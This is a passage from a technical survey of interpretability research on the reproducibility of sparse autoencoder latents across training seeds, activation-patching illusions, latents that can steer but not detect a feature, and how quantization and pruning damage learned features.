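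Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a much higher figure, a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable training choices. Their score is the average similarity of the matched pairs, not the share that exceed a threshold. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% of the latents would count as shared.

The two groups also disagree about which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent in the settings they chose. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) mentions one possible reason, that the SAEs had different numbers of latents that never fire.

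### Stable and unstable latents

When a latent from one run is missing from another, two runs aren't enough to tell whether it rarely appears or usually appears and was missed by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. About 52% were *stable*, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, with a match in at most 5%.

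The average of 75% is far above the 42% for Pythia-160M, although the threshold is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model, a different part of the network and smaller SAEs.

Their results for different types of SAE support Paulo and Belrose on the L1 penalty.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
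| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 SAEs reconstruct less accurately at similar sparsity, which could make them look more stable if they omit the difficult features. But the SAEs in the two middle L1 and TopK rows explain almost the same variance, and the L1 SAE is still more stable.

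Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling and formatting. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents from the reconstruction, and then four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. The unstable latents therefore contribute little to average performance, though one that fires on a few unusual inputs could still matter on those inputs.

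The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still had high-scoring automatic descriptions, as in earlier experiments with random transformers, but the share of latents that recurred across training runs fell sharply. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which automatic descriptions would not have done.

### One plane, many pairs of axes

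An unstable latent may still reflect real structure, because SAEs from different runs may agree on a region of activation space but divide it up differently. For example, suppose part of the activation lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in all directions around the centre. One run might describe each point using a horizontal and a vertical axis, while another uses perpendicular axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

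| Point | Readings on the horizontal and vertical axes | Readings on the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 5 and 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 3 and −4 |

Both pairs of axes reconstruct every point exactly. The rotated pair is sparser for (3, 4) and the original pair is sparser for (5, 0), but neither is sparser on average, because the points are equally common in every direction. The same is true of any other rotation, so which pair training finds depends on the random seed.

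SAE latents can't have negative activations, so an SAE needs at least three latents to represent every point in a plane. Their directions could be 120 degrees apart. If a second run learns the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, each latent's best match in the other run has a cosine similarity of 0.5. At a matching threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs share no latents, although they represent the same plane equally well.

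The ambiguity disappears if the points lie only on the horizontal and vertical axes. The original pair then needs one active latent per point and the rotated pair needs two, so sparsity favours the original.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 features in the plane were just as real, but they reappeared only about 25% of the time, and the latents matched their true directions poorly.

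The evidence from GPT-2 is consistent with this. The directions of the unstable latents effectively occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for those in other runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

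However, 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of an average direction, so some agreement between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one cause of instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

### Removing a latent and its match

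Researchers often want to use a latent to edit a model, so a match should have the same effect when they remove it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a latent from one SAE, separately ablated its match from another seed's SAE, and compared how the encoder's output changed. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

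‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass.

| Encoder and layer | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
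| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

No pair with a cosine of 0.7 or less passed in these three settings. No pair passed either when Li matched latents with those of an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents.

The usual threshold is therefore too lenient if the aim is to reproduce an intervention. A cheaper test from Li shows why. It compares what the two latents add at the edited layer, where the error is

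1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the strengths are equal, a pair fails when both cosines are 0.9 (an error of 0.38) and passes when both are 0.95 (about 0.20). A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would fail even if the two latents were always active together. This test predicted the full test's result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

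Li also tried replacing a poorly matched latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. This rarely worked either, succeeding for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weak matches in each setting. The two SAEs could still share a subspace. In the plane, no fixed weighting of the two rotated axes' contributions can reproduce the removal of the horizontal component alone. If only the plane recurs between runs, researchers can expect to reproduce the effect of removing the whole plane, but not of removing one latent in it.

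### More data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAEs, but the individual latents did not closely match theirs. The table gives the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of "shared".

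| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures measure how closely a small run resembles a large one, not whether two large runs would agree. The runs also may not have been independent. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latents have the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. In one of those two pairs, the latents had almost unrelated directions and different descriptions, so the match may reflect little more than a shared starting point.

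Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and trained on up to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%. More data reduces the dependence on the seed, but on this evidence it won't remove it.

### Smaller weights

Another approach is to penalize the squared size of the SAE's weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The penalty raised the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

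The penalty also killed most of the latents. In the SAE with 40 active at a time, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, since smaller SAEs tend to agree more anyway. They did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents. Still, the number of shared latents seems to have risen from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), so the penalty did more than delete unshared ones.

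The improvement in steering is less certain. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised SAE, counting only latents for which a language model produced a valid description. All 300 sampled latents from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalised SAE. If we count latents without a description as failures, the penalised SAE's rate falls to 8.0%.

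### Atomic features

Many researchers took the differences between runs as evidence that there is no single correct list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, had reached a similar conclusion by comparing SAEs of different sizes. They found that some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one when inserted into it, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. They also trained *meta-SAEs*, which break an SAE's decoder directions into sparse combinations of other directions, and concluded that the latents could be divided further.

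In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for the opposite view. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed list, and call the directions on this list atoms. They prove that the list is essentially unique if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

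A real SAE is usually too small to hold all the atoms. According to the *recovery principle*, it will then learn the most common ones. An SAE with *m* latents is guaranteed to recover atom *i* if

p_i ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + …)

where p_i is how often the atom is active, the atoms are numbered from most to least common, and *C* is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit.

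In an analogy from Peng and colleagues, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could invent one word for the combination. But to mention a tree elsewhere, they would need a second word to cancel the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would be more efficient. Varied data therefore favours atomic features over combinations of them.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, an SAE with 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only about 100 atoms, even if *C* is as low as 1. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that.

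The theory predicts that larger SAEs keep the common features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, at a cosine of 0.7, in every larger SAE. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

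The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting or absorption will return in a large enough SAE. For example, a latent for the prefix "a" in an SAE with 512 latents detected 96% of the cases that began with "ab". The closest equivalent detected only 24% in an SAE with 2,048 latents, but 95% in one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many active latents as the largest. This fits the evidence that a low L0 distorts latents, and may explain why earlier first-letter experiments found more absorption in larger SAEs.

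On this view, the latents that meta-SAEs can break down are "molecules", mixtures of atoms that a small SAE learns in order to save space. A latent in one of the SAEs with 4,096 latents responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and the largest SAE had a separate latent for each. But Peng and colleagues used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so they can't tell whether a still larger SAE would divide them further.

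### Can both be right?

The headline figures conflict less than they seem to, because the SAEs differ in size. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, while 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000, so the number of shared latents can rise while the percentage falls. The SAEs for Llama 3 8B could therefore share every feature that a small SAE would find and still differ in most of their latents.

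The theory also predicts that training runs will differ in their rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are less active on average, and in the experiments of Paulo and Belrose the latents that fired least were mostly orphans. But a fair number of orphans fired more often than the latents that all nine runs shared, which the recovery principle alone doesn't explain.

Shared subspaces might explain why repeated training runs find different features. The uniqueness proof requires any 2*K* atoms to have clearly independent directions, but three directions in the same plane cannot be independent. The features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in a plane break this assumption, and dense latents, which span similar subspaces but differ individually between seeds, may break it too. A model could have many well-separated features that every good SAE finds, along with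 crowded or continuous regions where no single set of axes is correct.

This account is still a guess, because the experiments used different kinds of activations. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas the other language-model SAEs were trained on residual stream or MLP activations at each token. Peng and colleagues list residual streams as a natural next test. It would help to train SAEs with several seeds at each size and report the number of shared latents as well as the percentage. If the atomic theory holds for residual streams, the number of shared latents should keep growing with the size of the SAE.

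### Why recurrence is neither sufficient nor necessary

Runs can agree because they started out alike. *Archetypal SAEs*, by Fel and colleagues, introduced SAEs that were meant to be more stable because each latent's direction has to be a weighted average of representative data points. Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs in the stability tests began with identical decoder directions, so they agreed perfectly before any training. With random starting points on Pythia-160M, archetypal SAEs differed more between runs than ordinary TopK SAEs did, with an average cosine distance of about 0.35 compared with 0.17.

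The measure can also make features appear to agree. If all activations have a large average component, directions close to that average look similar whatever else they represent. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and found that the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.36. After they subtracted the overall average from the activations, the similarity was 0.002.

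Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Similarities between these SAEs may therefore come partly from their starting weights.

Changing the seed doesn't help to expose an artefact if the training objective causes it. Training for sparsity favours letting the "short" latent absorb the "starts with S" direction in every run, so the same gap could appear in all 96 SAEs. A researcher who took recurrence as evidence that a feature is real would then be more confident in the wrong description.

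A genuine feature also doesn't have to recur across training runs. Suppose a model has 40,000 equally useful rare features and an SAE has room for 10,000 of them. If each run learns a random quarter of the features, any given feature will be missing from three runs out of four on average. It would not count as stable, although the model uses it as much as the others. The same can happen to a feature in a crowded subspace.

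Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across several seeds. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. This is a sensible way to get a reproducible description of common behaviour, but someone looking for a rare trigger should also keep the latents that have no match in other runs and test each one by ablating it on inputs where it fires.

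## Directions that steer a model but are not its own

Intervening on a direction can change a model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Interventions can therefore mislead, even though they seem safer than relying on a direction's cosine or description because they test what the model does. A latent can also fail in the opposite way, by pointing along a real feature but never firing when the feature is present. Evidence that a direction can steer a model is therefore different from evidence that it can be used to read the model.

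### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces some of a model's activations on one input with those from another. Makelov and colleagues give the example of the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves the activation of one component, such as an attention head. The experimenter then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to carry information about where the landmark is.

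*Subspace patching* replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction *v* of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

The component along *v* now matches the source prompt's, and everything at right angles to *v* is unchanged. Researchers often find *v* by training. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), for example, adjusts *v* until patching along it changes the output as intended.

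### A route the model never uses

Suppose part of a model's state is two numbers, (*a*, *b*). The number *a* is +1 or −1 depending on the input, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The output depends on *b*, but *b* is 0 on every input. This part of the state therefore has no effect on the output.

Patching from the state (1, 0) into the state (−1, 0) along the direction (1, 1)/√2 replaces the second state's reading along that direction, −0.707, with the first's, 0.707. The difference is 1.414, so the patch adds 1.414 times the direction, which is (1, 1), to (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). This makes *b* nonzero, so the output changes.

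| Patch direction | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | Unchanged |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Changed |

Makelov and colleagues call the *a* direction *disconnected* and the *b* direction *dormant*. Activations differ along the mixed direction because of *a*, and patching along it changes the output because of *b*. If the mixed direction makes an angle α with the *a* axis, the patch sets *b* to sin 2α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A training method that maximises the effect will therefore favour an equal mixture of *a* and *b*.

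A transformer's MLP layers contain many directions that could form such mixtures. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are therefore disconnected, and some of them will vary with the input. For almost any direction in the residual stream, there will also be a pattern of neuron activity that writes it, even if that pattern never occurs. Makelov and colleagues expect to find an effective patch in most MLPs that sit between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it, whether or not the MLP uses the feature.

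### Names and facts in GPT-2

They tested this on a task called *indirect object identification*. The model completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct answer here is "Mary". In an earlier study of GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

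Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to make the model answer "John". The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names, and how often the model switched to the incorrect name. A reduction above 100% means that the incorrect name has the higher logit on average.

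| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Switched answers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that the output matrix ignores. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so for that test they removed the part that three of the name-copying heads ignore.)

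The result for the whole MLP could also mean that the MLP has two features whose effects always cancel, and that patching the whole state changes both. In the two-number example, the second feature would be the direction (1, −1)/√2, since patching along it gives (0, −1), the opposite change in *b*. Makelov and colleagues consider this interpretation unlikely, partly because of a further experiment. They replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a direction in the random layer, and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original one, so an effective direction can exist in a layer that has learned nothing about names.

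They also found the effect in factual recall, using the larger GPT-2 XL. Trained directions in its MLPs could change the answer for the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome". This change disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output matrix, often works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in a range of middle layers, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention fails without its disconnected part. It is fine for an edit to create a new route, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

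### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation can also include a disconnected part.

Their main example is a small network from the original paper. It copies its input *x* into the first and third of its three hidden units, giving (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit seems to carry *x* to the output. But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which involves only the first two units, changes the output exactly as patching the third unit does.

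Wu and colleagues applied the removal test to the third unit, the supposedly genuine route. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this keeps only 20% of the effect. If the input is 1 and the source input is 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

However, the 20% comes from the length of the shortened vector, which is 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch gives an output of 5 and keeps the whole effect. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the illusory effect larger, but here it removes it.) Even with rescaling, the removal test can't distinguish the two routes in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction passes too. The output is a single number, so only one direction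 affects it, and removing the disconnected part from either candidate leaves that direction.

There may be no answer to which direction in the hidden layer is the network's own. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the layer's axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the input, and the network still computes the same function. Their claim about GPT-2 depends on the reasonable assumption that the MLP and the residual stream can be treated as separate parts of the model.

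The reply's criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit measure can show a large effect without any change in behaviour. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues answer that several heads contribute to the name signal, so one component that supplies half of the change is important. The model normally prefers the correct name by about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing the logit difference by 47% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a large change even though the answer stays the same.

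In the factual recall experiment, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction might only produce the answer from the source prompt, and they would not expect it to work for other facts. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects and places.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching in the residual stream switched about 70% of answers, and patching in the MLP switched 4%. The two groups therefore agree on what happens and disagree mainly about what to call it. The original paper establishes that a successful patch isn't enough to show that the model uses a direction, and the reply establishes that a disconnected part isn't enough to rule it out. The result from random weights and the failure of the whole-layer patch make an unused route the more likely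 explanation for the layer 8 MLP. It is still unclear how often such routes mislead researchers, because the evidence covers only two tasks and is weaker for factual recall.

### Latents that match but never fire

Patching can make a direction look important when the model doesn't use it. Conversely, an SAE latent's decoder direction can match a feature that the latent never detects.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such latents in SAEs trained on a toy network. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, representing the 22 most important and dropping the rest. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each. The one with four latents active at a time recovered the features well, while the one with 13 recovered them poorly.

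For each feature, Bal took the latent whose decoder direction was closest, ignoring sign. Bal then presented the feature by itself 500 times and recorded how often the latent fired. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired. In the good one, 2 of the 22 never fired, although both had a cosine above 0.9999. Removing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing, so Bal calls these latents *causally inert*.

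The paper's abstract describes the 17 latents as having passed a standard threshold, a cosine of at least 0.90, but only one did, so anyone using the threshold would have rejected the other 16. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over the computation, the results for the poor SAE were very different.

| Repeated experiment | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched at a cosine of 0.90 or more | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
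| Matched latents that never fired | 2 | 3 |

In the original runs, the poor SAE matched only about one feature in ten at this threshold. Bal attributes the change to the new set-up converging on different weights. The rates are unreliable because they changed so much, but both experiments found nearly perfect matches that never fired.

### How one latent can steer but not monitor

All five silent latents in the repeated experiment came from opposed pairs of features. For example, features 1 and 8 of the toy network pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. Latent 78 in the good SAE pointed along feature 1 and fired every time that feature was present. Feature 8 pushed the latent's pre-activation below zero, and the ReLU set it to zero. Because the matching ignored the sign of the cosine, latent 78 counted as an almost perfect match for both features.

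Latent 78 could still steer feature 8. Setting it to a negative value, which its encoder can't produce, moved the activation towards feature 8. The output for feature 8 then rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. In the other four pairs, this ratio was between 143 and 261. Bal describes such a latent as able to write a feature but unable to read it. A monitor based on latent 78 would miss feature 8 every time.

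The experimenter has to choose the correct sign when steering a latent. An early version of the code always pushed latents upwards, and in a test with an opposed match it measured a steering effect of exactly zero. This happened because the upward push strengthened the opposite feature, and the final ReLU hid any change in the target.

The sign also suggests a simpler explanation for some of these failures. The audit tested only the closest latent, but another latent, with a cosine slightly smaller in magnitude, may point towards feature 8 and fire for it. The SAE probably needs such a latent, because activations can't be negative and so latent 78 alone can't reconstruct feature 8. If so, the SAE can detect the feature, and the audit matched it to the wrong latent. Requiring a positive cosine would be an easy check.

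In a TopK SAE, a latent can also stay inactive because other latents always have higher readings and fill the k available places. Bal thinks this explains most of the 17 cases in the first experiment. This mechanism differs from absorption, which occurs only when one feature is a more specific case of another.

The evidence from a real language model is very limited. Bal tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, with eight prompts that contained each concept and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven latents never fired. With only seven latents, the true share that never fire could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. The concept directions were also only estimates, taken from the difference between average activations. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy,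 cryptography and law, which may be due more to those estimates than to the SAE.

### Reading and steering in larger models

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares reading and steering in six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 12 tasks such as giving antonyms, capitals and past tenses. To make a steering vector for a task, Nadaf averaged the activations on prompts with correct worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts with incorrect ones. Nadaf read activations with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens those activations favour.

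Steering worked where the logit lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the logit lens worked where steering failed in only three. Both methods worked or both failed in the other 59. Nadaf had expected steering to fail more often than the logit lens. The threshold was low: a method counted as working if it succeeded more than 10% of the time.

One explanation is that these vectors specify the task, so a vector that makes a model produce antonyms doesn't have to contain any particular antonym. Nadaf found that even vectors with over 90% accuracy favoured an incoherent set of tokens when put directly through the output step. The vectors also worked best in early layers, whereas answers were readable with the logit lens only in late ones. These results don't show that the activations lacked the information, because a trained probe might have detected what the logit lens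 missed.

Similarly, a single neuron that seems polysemantic from the inputs that activate it may have a much clearer role in the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both in the context of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in that of the authorship of the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

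Steering vectors also don't seem to be made of the SAE latents one would expect. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down vectors for 950 concepts into SAE latents for Gemma 2 2B. Across four steering methods and five layers, the latent for the intended concept ranked in the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. This is a reason not to infer a vector's contents from its effect on behaviour. But some of these failures may come from the SAE, which can miss or split features, or from the labels on its latents.

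### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should only make that concept stronger, so this result shows that a steering vector need not stand for just one.

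In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task. If vectors combined the way features are supposed to, the sum would have produced both original behaviours.

A few ReLU neurons are enough to do this. If *s* is the strength of a vector, the combination

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

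equals 1 at a strength of 2 and zero at 1, 3 and 4. A network with several such combinations could respond differently at each strength. Similarly, ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1) is zero when either of two vectors is present alone at strength 1, and becomes 1 when both are. Training a vector can exploit whatever responses of this kind the later layers already have.

Some may object that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt trained them to behave this way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and SAE directions are not obviously more natural, that trained vectors often steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. That is fair, and one possible definition is that a direction is natural if the model produces it on ordinary inputs, at the strengths used for steering. The experiments don't show that the trained vectors meet this definition and, as Hewitt accepts,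 they don't rule out that some features behave linearly. They do show that a direction's success at one strength is poor evidence about what it means at another strength or in combination with other directions.

### What a causal test has to include

The evidence for the residual stream direction from the name task is convincing because Makelov and colleagues did more than patch it. They showed that activations along it differ clearly between the two name orders, and that the heads known to send the position signal write to it. Its cosine with the direction that most affects the attention of the name-copying heads was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They could therefore trace the signal from the components that produce it to those that use it.

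For an intervention to count as evidence that a model computes with a direction, the test should include the following.

- The experimenter should measure the direction on ordinary inputs and check that the intervention stays within the range of values found there. In the two-number example, a patched value of *b* = 1 would stand out immediately, because *b* is otherwise always 0.
- The experimenter should patch the whole component and repeat the original patch without the disconnected part, rescaled to length 1. If either patch fails, the effect may depend on an unused route. It could also come from features that cancel, so the next step is to trace which components write and read the direction.
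- The experimenter should run the same search on a null model, such as a layer with random weights.
- The test inputs should be new, and the results should include how often the answer changes as well as the shift in logits.

A latent intended for a monitor must also fire on varied examples that contain the feature, and ablating it there should affect the predicted output more than other outputs. Steering can't replace this test, since latent 78 steered feature 8 without ever detecting it. The experimenter should test a steering vector at several strengths, with both signs where they make sense, and in the combinations people will use.

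## Features in pruned and quantized models

Researchers usually study a language model at full precision, but the copy that people use is often compressed. Compression changes the weights, so a latent or probe that worked in the original may not work in the copy. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) reports that when the weights of Gemma 2 2B were rounded to 6 bits, about half of an SAE's latents no longer closely followed their original activity. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that SAEs trained on an original model worked only slightly less well on a pruned one. These results are compatible because the first study compared the activity of individual latents before and after compression, while the second measured how well the SAE worked as a whole.

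### How rounding and pruning change the weights

The simplest way to quantize a model is *round-to-nearest*, which allows only evenly spaced values. For *b* bits, the spacing *s* is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, and a weight *w* becomes

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Suppose the largest weight in the group is 0.8 and we want to store a weight of 0.1.

| Bits | Spacing *s* | *w* / *s* | Rounded | Stored weight |
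|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 / 127 = 0.0063 | 15.9 | 16 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.8 / 7 = 0.114 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.114 |

The error is under 1% at 8 bits and 14% at 4 bits, where any weight smaller than 0.057 becomes zero. Duan measured an average error across Gemma 2 2B of 1.2% of the size of the weights at 8 bits, 4.9% at 6 bits and 21% at 4 bits. Engineers often use more careful methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, which reduce the error that rounding causes, and NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 values suit normally distributed weights.

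*Magnitude pruning* sets the smallest weights to zero. *Wanda* also considers how strong a weight's input usually is, and gives the weight from input *j* to output *i* the score

|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where X_j lists the values of input *j* over a sample of text. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 and a weight of 0.2 on an input of size 10. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 first. Wanda scores the two weights 0.5 and 2, so it removes the 0.5 first. Unlike the deletion of virtual weights to analyse the one-layer model, this kind of pruning changes the model that people use.

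### A fixed SAE before and after rounding

Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded models and applied the same SAE to both sets of activations. A latent "survives" if the correlation across tokens between its activations in the two models exceeds 0.9, is "degraded" if the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is "damaged" if it is lower. Duan excluded latents active on fewer than about one token in 1,000, which left 7,144 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 5,688 in layer 4 of Pythia-70M.

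| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
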